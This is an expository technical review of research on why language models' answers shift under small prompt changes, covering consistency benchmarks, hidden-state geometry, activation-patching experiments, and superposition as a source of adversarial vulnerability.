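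*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent measurements. The exam has 544 text and image questions that people find easy, in families of four closely related questions. It measures whether a model is right every time, across repeated attempts and across the family. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single attempt, but averaged 86% when they had to be consistent. Across all 18, the gap between the rate of succeeding at least once and the rate of succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

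The fall from about 97% to 86% does not measure sensitivity to wording. Requiring repeated success lowers the score even when wording has no effect. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt would get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The questions in a family are related tasks, not necessarily rewordings of one question. Kelly and colleagues also chose their starting questions from those that at least one of five models had already failed, so the failure rates overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general.

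Still, the wide range between models suggests that consistency on simple tasks can improve a lot. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress by leading models over the preceding six months but gives no figures. More reasoning before answering helped mainly with text and symbols, and much less with visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. In Brittlebench, step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate overall but reduced its average drop under three word-level edits only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

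## How a small change in the prompt travels through the model

Researchers compare a model's hidden states for the original and perturbed prompts, layer by layer, to find where inside the model a small edit takes effect. Measuring only the output can show that the edit changes the answer, but not where in the model this happens.

### From token to hidden state

Suppose a user misspells "medicine" as "medicnie" in the prompt "Is this medicine safe for children? Answer yes or no." The tokenizer probably has a single token for "medicine" but splits the misspelling into several. The model looks up a vector, or embedding, for each token, so the misspelling changes the vectors at that point in the prompt. In most recent models, the embeddings of the other words stay the same.

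Each layer then updates the hidden states in two steps, which *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) writes in essence as

$$\hat h_l = h_l + \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat h_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_l))$$

Attention brings information from earlier tokens into a token's hidden state. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, then processes each token's state separately. Normalisation rescales a state to a standard size. Since tokens can't attend to later tokens, the typo can't affect the states of the tokens before it, and it reaches the last token only through attention. After the final layer, the model normalises the last token's state and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits.

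The step that determines a model's answer can come in a late layer. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked small models how often "apple" appears in a list of ten apples. Llama-3.2-3B answered 14 when spaces separated the words and 10 when commas did. Venkatesh applied the model's output step to its intermediate hidden states to see which number ranked highest. With spaces, 10 ranked highest after layers 24 and 25 of 28, and then the MLP in layer 26 raised 14 above it. A linear regression on the hidden states could still recover the correct count, so Venkatesh concludes that the model had the right count and overwrote it. But the regression may have picked up the length of the prompt, because the prompts used to test it differed only in how many words they listed.

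### From logits to probabilities

The last step has an exact limit. Suppose no logit changes by more than $d$. In the softmax formula, the numerator $\exp(z_i)$ then changes by a factor between $e^{-d}$ and $e^{d}$, and so does the sum in the denominator. Each probability therefore satisfies

$$e^{-2d} \le \frac{p'_i}{p_i} \le e^{2d}$$

At a temperature $T$ other than 1, $d/T$ replaces $d$. The odds of any event also change by a factor of at most $e^{2d}$. For a given change in odds, the probability changes most when its old and new values are equally far from 0.5 on opposite sides, so total variation is at most $\tanh(d/2)$.

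| Largest logit change $d$ | Largest factor for one probability | Largest total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 7.39 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 0.76 |

Only rare tokens can come close to the largest factor. With two tokens and $d = 0.5$, raising one logit by $d$ and lowering the other by $d$ increases the first token's probability from 0.01 to 0.027, a factor of 2.7, but from 0.50 to only 0.73. The change can also be far below the limit. Adding 5 to every logit changes no probability, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

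### Liu and Chu's first-order bound

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, connect the change in probability to the hidden states. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and let $\pi(y \mid h)$ be the probability of token $y$ when the rest of the model continues from $h$. For small changes, the logarithm of this probability is roughly linear in $h$:

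$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^\top (h_1 - h_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla_h \log \pi$ lists how quickly the log probability changes with each number in the hidden state. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so

$$|\Delta \log \pi(y \mid h)| \lesssim \|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|h_1 - h_0\|$$

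If the gradient has length 0.1 and the hidden states are 5 apart, the bound is 0.5, and the token's probability changes by a factor of at most about 1.65.

Liu and Chu computed both lengths at every layer of 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, with up to 4 billion parameters. They placed 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets in the 12 templates from *ProSA*, and added 500 open-ended instructions from Alpaca. In Llama-3.2-3B, on the science questions of ARC Challenge, the distance between hidden states grew from nearly 0 to about 70. The gradient shrank with depth, but too little to stop the bound from rising. The bound rose with depth in every model.

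For comparison, Liu and Chu trained ResNet-101, an image classifier. Its representations of images from the same class moved closer together through the first three of its four stages, then apart in the last. Liu and Chu conclude that language models disperse prompts with the same meaning, whereas smaller networks cluster similar inputs, and that this dispersal explains prompt sensitivity.

They also found that within each family, models with a higher average bound had a higher PromptSensiScore, meaning their correctness varied more between wordings. This is weak support, since there were only two or three models per family.

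In nine of the 11 models, the template accounted for more of the variation in logits than the question did. Some of this variation may have no effect on the answer. Raw logits include shifts common to all tokens, which the softmax function cancels. A template that ends in "Answer:" may also make every option letter more likely without changing which one is most likely.

Typos usually moved the hidden states furthest, followed by changes to spacing, punctuation and capitals, and then by replacing one to three words with synonyms. Liu and Chu contradict themselves on how substituting a word compares with adding or reordering words. They write in the main text that substitution moves the states less, but in the appendix that it moves them more in all cases.

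### Why a high bound is weak evidence

A high upper bound leaves room for a large shift but doesn't show that one happens. To first order, the change in log probability is

$$\|\nabla_h \log \pi\| \cdot \|\Delta h\| \cdot \cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradient and the change in the hidden state. If they are perpendicular, the log probability stays the same however far the state moves. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, about the size of Llama-3.2-3B's hidden states, the cosine between two random directions is typically below 0.02, so the bound would be more than 50 times the actual change. A prompt edit doesn't move the state in a random direction, but the bound leaves out the angle altogether.

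Liu and Chu report in their appendix that when they tracked the probability of a digit instead of an option letter, the bound was higher but the measured change in log probability was much smaller.

The rise of the bound with depth is also hard to interpret. At every layer the bound limits the same quantity, the change in the final log probability, so a rising bound doesn't mean a growing shift. The formula also uses the hidden state of only one token, apparently the last. Four of the 12 templates end in "Answer:", so in models like Llama the last token's embedding is identical for all four. Between any two of them, the distance therefore starts at zero and can only grow from there. The bound also starts at zero, even if the outputs differ, because the difference between the prompts is still in the earlier tokens.

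The linear approximation is also reliable only for small changes, and a distance of 70 may not be small. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, tested a similar approximation on Qwen3-32B by using it to predict which rewordings would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. They scored predictions by AUROC, the probability that a random failure receives a higher risk score than a random success. Guessing would score 0.5. Halfway through the model, the linear approximation scored 0.683. Predictions based on the original answer's lead over its closest competitor scored 0.869, although that lead contains no information about the rewording.

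The linear approximation is more accurate near the output. At layer 54 of 64, Hu and colleagues replaced the last token's state with the one from the reworded prompt. This changed the correct answer's lead by 0.90 logit units on average, and the approximation was off by 0.18.

### The steering experiment

Liu and Chu also ran one prompt, overwrote its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from a reworded prompt, and let the model continue. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC Challenge, the two prompts' log probabilities for the correct answer differed by 2.49 on average without the overwrite, a factor of about 12 in probability. Overwriting the state reduced the difference to 1.66 when done a quarter of the way through the model, 1.06 when done halfway through, and 0.73 when done three quarters of the way through. Every model and dataset showed the same pattern. Liu and Chu take this as proof that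 the distance between hidden states causes prompt sensitivity.

Much of this pattern follows from the design. The logits depend only on the last token's final state, so overwriting that state after the last layer would make the outputs identical in any model, robust or fragile. Overwriting it slightly earlier leaves only a few layers in which the outputs can separate again. What remains is more informative. The difference of 0.73 must come from the last quarter of the model, where attention still reads the original prompt's earlier tokens. (If the experiment had replaced every token's state, nothing would have remained.)

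The swap also removes the whole difference between the two states, both its length and its direction, so it can't show that the length is what matters. Testing that would require a comparison with changes of equal length in other directions.

### Whether models really spread similar prompts apart

The contrast with ResNet depends on how Liu and Chu measured distance. They rescaled the image features to length 1 before comparing them, but not the language models' hidden states. Hidden states tend to grow longer with depth because every layer adds to them, as *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains. For example, two states of length 10 with an angle of 20 degrees between them are 3.5 apart. If their length grows to 100 and the angle halves, they are 17 apart, even though they point in more similar directions.

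*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that each block normalises its input, so the result depends far more on the direction of the incoming state than on its length.

Whether training brings equivalent prompts closer together or pushes them apart can depend on whether the distance is measured before or after normalisation. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, split the same text into different tokens and tracked how far this moved the last token's state in OLMo-2-7B as training progressed. The average displacement shrank in the early and middle layers but grew in the final one, which differs from the layer before it only by a normalisation step. The same happened with typos.

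Changes in hidden states also grow with depth when prompts differ in meaning. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave six models different instructions, such as asking for a text's topic or its emotion. The change in hidden states grew almost steadily with depth, from at most 0.01 on their scale in the early layers to between 0.1 and 1 at the top. A model has to separate such prompts to follow instructions. Growth would indicate fragility only if harmless rewordings moved the states about as far as real changes of meaning, and Liu and Chu didn't make that comparison.

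Several studies suggest that models compress some differences and enlarge others. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually changed one prompt's hidden state into another's. The output hardly changed within certain regions of the residual stream but changed sharply at their boundaries. These boundaries were sharper in larger models and after more training. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) found a similar structure in newer models with about 8 billion parameters. Layers compressed small differences around a natural hidden state but stretched the space between the states of unrelated texts.

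In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated hidden states in an early layer of six models and measured the effect near the output. Rotations below a threshold had little effect, and the threshold depended on the direction. When they measured the effect on the output by KL divergence, the most sensitive directions produced up to about 70 times the response of the least sensitive.

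This structure also makes the linear approximation less reliable. Where the output barely responds, the gradient is close to zero, so the formula predicts almost no change even for a move that crosses a boundary. Liu and Chu's bound can therefore be too low as well as too high. But these experiments altered hidden states artificially, so they don't show how often an ordinary typo crosses a boundary.

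### One perturbation, several measurements

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how six kinds of perturbation affect outputs, hidden states and attention heads (the separate units of an attention block). They used 300 Wikipedia passages and six small models, four versions of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5. The table shows results for the smallest GPT-2 at a perturbation rate of 30%. Output divergence is the edit distance between the texts generated from the clean and perturbed inputs, scaled from 0 to 1. Negative log-likelihood is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability, and was 3.92 without perturbation.

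| Perturbation | Output divergence | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 6.02 |

The ranking of the perturbations depends on whether it is based on output divergence or negative log-likelihood. Random characters changed the generated text most, but random tokens raised the negative log-likelihood most. Random tokens and random words produced nearly the same output divergence but clearly different likelihoods.

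Changing 30% of characters alters 83% of five-letter words, while changing 30% of words alters only 30% of them, so the rates aren't equivalent either. All these edits change far more of the text than the occasional typo in a real prompt.

Chan and colleagues used centred kernel alignment to compare the patterns of similarities within two sets of hidden states. Similarity to the clean states was lowest for character edits and typos, and stayed fairly high for shuffled tokens. The low similarity is partly due to misalignment, because typos change the number of tokens in a word and the comparison can then pair states that belong to different words. Only random tokens and shuffling keep the number of tokens fixed.

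Chan and colleagues measured how much more widely each of GPT-2's 144 attention heads spread its attention after a perturbation. They also replaced each head's output in the perturbed run with its output from the clean run, to see how much of the original prediction this recovered. The two measurements identified different heads. Under random token substitution, attention spread most in induction heads, which continue sequences that have appeared before (a correlation of 0.57), but restoring these heads did not help more than restoring others (−0.15). Restoring helped most for heads that tend to copy a token into the output (0.74), whose attention had spread little more than average (0.13). Chan and colleagues caution that the copying heads may simply have more influence on the output in general.

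The choice of replacement matters as well as the number of edits. At the same positions, replacement tokens that an algorithm picked to do damage raised GPT-2's negative log-likelihood to 11.03, compared with 8.52 for random ones. The algorithm's picks did more damage than random tokens in all six models.

### Direction as well as size

Hu and colleagues provide the comparison that the steering experiment lacks. They rewrote 500 exam questions in six ways, for example by adding irrelevant information or changing the sentence structure. Among questions that a model answered correctly in their original form, the rewrites led to wrong answers in 8.1% of cases for Qwen3-32B and 7.2% for Gemma 4 31B. Some of these wrong answers may be justified, because a strict AI check of a sample rejected three of the six kinds of rewrite for changing the task.

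Three measurements together predicted most of the failures: the original answer's lead over the second-ranked answer, the distance between the two prompts' hidden states at a late layer, and the factor by which this distance grew over the next few layers. Their combined AUROC was 0.953 for Qwen and 0.910 for Gemma, compared with 0.869 and 0.787 for the lead alone. On a second dataset, ReClor, the lead alone predicted Qwen's failures better than the three measurements combined (0.956 against 0.926), although only 15 rewrites failed there.

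How far a prompt change moves a hidden state can't fully explain its effect on the answer. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the correct answer's lead equals the first. The changes (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 3) all have length 3, but the lead rises by 3, falls by 3 and stays the same, respectively. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that even the distance at both layers and its growth between them don't determine the effect on the answer.

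To test this in Qwen, they took 72 failed rewrites and moved the last token's state at layer 54 halfway back to its state in the original prompt. For comparison, they also moved it the same distance in other directions.

| Direction of the change | Average gain in the correct answer's lead | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the original state | 2.153 | 51.4% |
| Random | 0.013 | 2.8% |
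| Random, perpendicular to the correction | −0.005 | 1.6% |

The controls rule out the size of the change as the explanation. But the original state belongs to a correct answer, so moving towards it might only add a signal for the correct letter, such as B. Hu and colleagues tested this on new questions, with the options in four different orders, by altering only the output of the attention block in layer 54. A question's own correction repaired 16 of 37 failures. Corrections from other questions with the same correct letter repaired 10 of 148, and random ones repaired none of 148. The letter therefore explains only a small part of the effect, although the 37 failures come from just 23 questions.

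An earlier test of corrections to single components, which included both successful and failed rewrites, found no clear benefit on average, although the corrections brought the two prompts' hidden states at layer 54 about 10% closer together. A smaller distance is therefore not enough to improve the answers, partly because some rewrites help the model and moving back to the original state undoes the improvement. This is hard to reconcile with Liu and Chu's view that distance causes sensitivity.

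The last token's state carries only part of the change. On ReClor, rewording the whole prompt changed the correct answer's lead by 1.15 on average. The effect of replacing only the last token's state at layer 54 differed from this by 0.39, or about a third, even though only ten layers remained.

Hu and colleagues also did not find one direction that always leads to failure. Of the 32 rewrites that failed in at least one option order, 28 failed in only one and none failed in all four. They computed each correction from the original prompt with the options in the same order, and did not test whether a correction for one order works in another.

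## Entangled representations as a cause of large shifts

A typo in a question about whether a medicine is safe for children can affect the model's answer, even though it is irrelevant to the medicine's safety. One proposed explanation is that models encode different pieces of information in overlapping directions of the hidden state, called entanglement, so changing one piece alters the readout of another.

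### Features as overlapping directions

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as "is in French" or "contains a spelling error". According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature $i$ has its own direction $v_i$ in the space of hidden states, here a vector of length 1, and an activation $a_i$ that measures how strongly the property is present. The hidden state is roughly the sum of all the features:

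$$h \approx \sum_i a_i v_i$$

A later layer can read feature $j$ by taking the dot product of the hidden state with $v_j$. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the result as

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The first term is the feature's own activation. The remaining terms are interference from every other active feature, in proportion to its overlap with feature $j$. If "contains a spelling error" has an overlap of 0.1 with "safe for children", a typo that activates the first feature at 2 adds 0.2 to the readout of "safe for children", although the medicine is the same.

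Superposition makes some entanglement unavoidable. A space of $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, so if a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, some features must overlap. In Llama 3 8B, for example, the hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, and the output layer compares it with a separate direction for each of more than 128,000 tokens. Features can also overlap when there are enough dimensions for all of them, but a later layer can then often avoid the interference by reading each feature along a direction perpendicular to all the others. No linear readout can do this for every feature when there are more features than dimensions.

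A nonlinear readout can still work if the features are rarely active together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, discusses two such features that share a single dimension. Suppose they point in opposite directions, so the hidden value is $a_1 - a_2$, and the readout treats positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second. If the first has an activation of 0.8 and the second is inactive, the readout is correct. If an unusual input also activates the second at 0.6, the hidden value falls to 0.2. The first feature then seems to have lost three quarters of its strength, and the second seems absent. Interference that is harmless on familiar text can therefore become severe when an input combines features in an unusual way.

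### How small overlaps add up

Suppose a model assigns "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.50 each, so the gap between their logits is zero. Rewording the prompt then activates ten irrelevant features, each of which overlaps slightly with the directions for the two answers and changes the gap by 0.3. For a gap $g$, the probability of "yes" is $1/(1+e^{-g})$.

| Contributions to the gap | Total change | Probability of "yes" |
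|---|---|---|
| All ten favour "yes" | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| Eight favour "yes", two favour "no" | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| Random signs, typical size | ±0.95 | 0.72 or 0.28 |
| Five favour each answer | 0 | 0.50 |

When the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel. The typical change is 0.3 × √10, or about 0.95, and all ten shift the output toward "yes" in only one of 1,024 cases.

The difference between the worst case and the typical case grows with the number of features. A thousand features that each contribute 0.03 still change the gap by about 0.95 if their signs are random, but by 30 if they are aligned, which makes "yes" practically certain. An attacker can search for an edit that aligns them, which someone who mistypes a word does not do, so successful attacks are weak evidence about ordinary rewordings. But the effects of ordinary edits aren't entirely random. In Lacalamita's experiments,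 typos and dialect moved film recommendations in a consistent direction.

If "yes" instead starts with a lead of 4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.98, ten aligned contributions against it lower the probability to 0.73, while ten random ones typically leave it above 0.95.

### Attacks on networks with too few dimensions

To test whether superposition can cause this kind of vulnerability, Stevinson and colleagues built small networks in which they could control superposition. Each input contains several numbers for each class, and the correct answer is the class whose numbers have the largest total. The network linearly compresses the input into a hidden state with fewer dimensions than there are classes, then linearly computes one logit per class. This forces the classes to share dimensions, but the networks still classify more than 95% of inputs correctly.

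An attacker who wants to turn answer A into answer B has to raise B's logit relative to A's. If $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input, and $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the output directions of the two classes, a change $\delta$ to the input raises the gap by $(w_B - w_A)^\top W_e\,\delta$. Among all changes of a given length, the most effective one is proportional to

$$W_e^\top (w_B - w_A)$$

For a change of a given total length, the attacker moves the gap furthest by changing every input number in proportion to its effect on the gap, including numbers that are evidence for unrelated classes. Suppose that one unit of evidence for B raises the gap by 0.8, one unit for A lowers it by 0.8, and 20 unrelated inputs each raise it by 0.3 through interference. Changing all 22 inputs then moves the gap 55% further than a change of the same length to only the two relevant ones.

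Stevinson and colleagues checked the prediction with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly changes the input in the direction that increases the error fastest. The cosine similarity between the attacks it found and the predicted ones was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30. For random directions, it was about zero. However, in a linear network the gradient of the gap is exactly the predicted direction, so a gradient-based attack should find it whether or not the classes overlap.

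The control experiments are better evidence that overlap matters. When the hidden state had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When the number of dimensions stayed fixed and the number of classes grew, accuracy under attack fell steadily, though some of that fall may have occurred because the two largest totals tend to be closer together when there are more classes. When one class was forced to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes had no effect on its inputs.

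The same mechanism could explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points and varied how often pairs of classes were active together in the training data. When the classes were independent, the networks arranged their directions differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. Pairing the classes raised the transfer rate to 33%. With a cyclic pattern, in which neighbouring classes were often active together, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred. Rotating all the directions together makes no difference, because the overlaps between them stay the same.

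The next tests used vision transformers, which are image classifiers with many nonlinear layers, and added a bottleneck before the output layer. In one case, an attack that made the network mistake a truck for a car also raised the logit for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". Stevinson and colleagues predicted such side effects from the overlaps between the output directions, then correlated the predictions with the measured effects. They left out the original and target classes because including them would have inflated the correlation. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 image classes, the correlation was 0.89 with a 2-dimensional bottleneck and 0.16 with a 10-dimensional one. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

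A bottleneck can also arise without anyone designing one. Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

These correlations describe what successful attacks look like, not how often attacks succeed. Attacks on image classifiers follow the overlaps, but the correlations don't show that removing the overlaps would make the classifiers safer. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. They also point out that the number of dimensions doesn't determine the attack, because two output layers with equally tight bottlenecks can have quite different overlaps.

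### Changing the amount of superposition

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition and robustness affect each other. Their toy network is trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. The less often each feature is active, the more features the network packs into each dimension. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity, then attacked each with input changes whose norm was 10% of the average input's. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except for one dip in vulnerability where features formed pairs in opposite directions.

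To test the reverse, Gorton and Lewis trained similar networks partly on adversarial inputs. These networks became more robust and packed fewer features into each dimension. In one comparison, average interference was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one. The robust networks also withstood attacks better than expected from their remaining superposition, and Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are less vulnerable than others.

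The first test's result has two possible explanations besides superposition, because changing the sparsity changes the data as well as the network. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the sparser networks look safer, because fewer of their units are active and able to pass on an attack. The second test supports their argument, because it compared robust and ordinary networks on data of the same sparsity.

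The evidence from a realistic network is less direct. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks of different strengths. Since the true features of these networks are unknown, they trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a hidden state from a small number of learned directions. The hidden states of the more robust classifiers were easier to reconstruct, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. They say they have no other hypothesis for this result. Another possible explanation is that a robust classifier ignores fine textures, which would leave the autoencoder with less to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlapped just as much.

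Shi and colleagues' review gives more reasons for caution about this kind of measurement. They describe sparse autoencoders that scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. A good score therefore doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses. The amount of superposition also depends on the readout. In their example of two features in one dimension, a nonlinear readout recovers both almost perfectly when they are rarely active, while any linear readout misses at least half of the variance of each. Anyone who claims that one network has more superposition than another should state which readout, data and error tolerance they assume.

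Even if the interpretation of the ResNet18 result is right, the experiment shows that training for robustness reduces superposition, not that reducing superposition makes a realistic network more robust. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not test this because they had no way to control superposition in real models.

### How precisely the hidden state must be placed

Overlap is easiest to establish in a language model's output layer, because its directions are known and there are far more tokens than dimensions. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) analyses how this limits the distributions that a model can produce. The target distributions it considers give $k$ tokens equal probability and all others zero. If the hidden state has at least $2k$ dimensions and can be placed perfectly, the output layer can represent every such distribution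 exactly in the limit of very large logits.

Real networks can't place the hidden state perfectly, so a second theorem allows for an error of relative size $\tau$, measured as a fraction of the hidden state's length. It assumes random output directions and somewhat more dimensions, in proportion to $k \log(d/k)$, where $d$ is the size of the vocabulary. The KL divergence from the target then stays below $\varepsilon$, whatever the direction of the error, if

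$$\tau \le \frac{c\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{\sqrt{k}\,\log\big(d/(k\varepsilon)\big)}$$

where $c$ is a fixed constant that the theorem leaves unspecified.

The factor of $\sqrt{k}$ comes from geometry. A hidden state of length 1 can have a dot product of 1 with a single output direction. If it favours 100 nearly perpendicular directions equally, its dot product with each is about $1/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.1. The model must scale up these small values to separate the 100 tokens from the rest of the vocabulary, which also magnifies any error in the hidden state. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 nats, the permitted error for 100 tokens is about a quarter of that for four.

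The theorem guarantees robustness for a pair of prompts if both hidden states are within $\tau$ of the same ideal state. Both output distributions are then within $\varepsilon$ of the target, so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation between them is at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, or 0.14 in this example. With a larger error, this construction no longer guarantees a small shift, though the shift may still be small. The construction also uses random output directions, which trained models don't have.

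Contexts also interfere with each other because they share one output layer. Zucchet and colleagues model this layer as a sum of stored patterns, one for each context. Each context's logits are then the correct values plus noise from every other context whose hidden state overlaps with its own. More ambiguous contexts affect more tokens and create more noise, so the number of distributions the layer can store falls roughly as $1/k$. Output layers they trained in the usual way stored 7 to 15 times as many distributions as this simple model, but the number fell with ambiguity in a similar way.

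Zucchet and colleagues then trained a small language model on text generated from known word statistics. Among contexts that appeared equally often, the model's distribution was further from the true one when more words could plausibly come next. The extra error was probability the model gave to words that should have had none. A larger hidden state reduced the error in ambiguous contexts but made almost no difference where only one word could follow. They also found larger errors in more ambiguous contexts in the language model OLMo-2 1B, using the 13-billion-parameter version as a stand-in for the true distribution.

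These experiments measure how accurately a model learns a distribution, not how far the distribution moves when someone rewords the prompt. We can reasonably expect larger shifts on ambiguous prompts, but the softmax function could cause them even if no two features overlap, because it is more sensitive at intermediate probabilities.

### Whether wording and meaning overlap

Entanglement can explain sensitivity to paraphrases only if features of the wording interfere with features of the meaning. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied how separate the two are in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They represented a sentence's grammatical structure by its sequence of parts of speech, so "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" has the same structure as "A clever fox hid behind a bush". To get a vector for a structure,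 they averaged the hidden states of many sentences that share it, whose different meanings should largely cancel out. For the meaning, they averaged the hidden states of a sentence's translations into six languages.

They then removed each vector from the original sentence's hidden states by subtracting their component along it. If structure and meaning occupied perpendicular directions, removing one would leave the other intact. Compared with removing the meaning of an unrelated sentence, removing the original sentence's meaning hardly changed the similarity between sentences with the same structure. But removing the structure made paraphrases noticeably less similar, mainly in the middle layers, though removing the meaning had a larger effect.

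Two further tests measured how well a simple classifier could identify a sentence's structure, and how often the correct paraphrase was among the three closest matches. The table shows the best result from any layer.

| Removed from the hidden state | Structure identified | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| Meaning | 85% | 66% |
| Structure | 10% | 90% |

In this test, removing the structure made paraphrases slightly easier to find. This is hard to reconcile with the drop in similarity, although the two tests use different measures and the best layer may not represent the others.

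The drop in similarity may also have a cause other than entanglement. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that removing the structure may delete part of the meaning, such as where a noun stands relative to the verb. "The dog chased the boy" and "The boy chased the dog" differ only in word order, and a model should treat them differently. Overlap is a problem when a change in wording that preserves the meaning changes the readout, and these tests can't isolate such cases.

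The study also differs from the perturbations that researchers apply to prompts. Its sentences have at most ten words, and it compares grammatical structures, not typos or templates. The two vectors together account for at most about 40% of the squared length of the hidden states in the middle layers. Acevedo and colleagues did not remove anything while the model was generating text, so the study doesn't show whether doing so would have changed the output. Their results are consistent with a model that separates wording from meaning fairly well but not completely. It is unknown how much of the output's instability comes from the remaining overlap.

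### Evidence for clean neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Much of the case for superposition came from polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an early image classifier responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Cammarata's essay argues both contain a pointed, V-shaped outline. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. On this view, a neuron starts with one concept and gradually acquires related ones.

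Cammarata also reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that treats the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 90% of these sides had one main function, about 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. For the older GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a figure of about 70% in a random sample of 500 neurons. Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons in 2023, but the tools and standards have since changed, and Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, cautions against comparing the two audits directly.

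Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Nanda also doubts that explaining part of what a neuron does can guarantee a complete picture. A neuron may respond mainly to one thing and slightly to hundreds of others. Examining only its main response would miss these weak effects, which can add up to interference.

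The hidden state can be entangled even if each neuron has one clear meaning. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers, and each neuron adds its output to a 1,600-dimensional hidden state along its own direction. A layer's 6,400 directions can't all be perpendicular in 1,600 dimensions. Conversely, Shi and colleagues explain that neurons can be polysemantic even when features don't overlap. Rotating a set of perpendicular feature directions away from the neurons makes each neuron respond to several features, but the features stay perpendicular.

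Cammarata's findings weaken the argument that polysemantic neurons show concepts are packed together arbitrarily. They are weaker evidence on whether overlapping directions make outputs unstable. If the concepts that overlap are mostly related, interference should also tend to favour related answers. Stevinson and colleagues' image classifiers had this kind of structure, with "cat" closer to "dog" than to less similar classes.

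### The missing experiment in language models

The causal evidence that superposition makes networks fragile comes from toy models. The evidence from image classifiers concerns the form of attacks and the effects of robust training. No published experiment seems to have varied the amount of entanglement in a language model and measured how far its output distribution moves when the prompt changes slightly.

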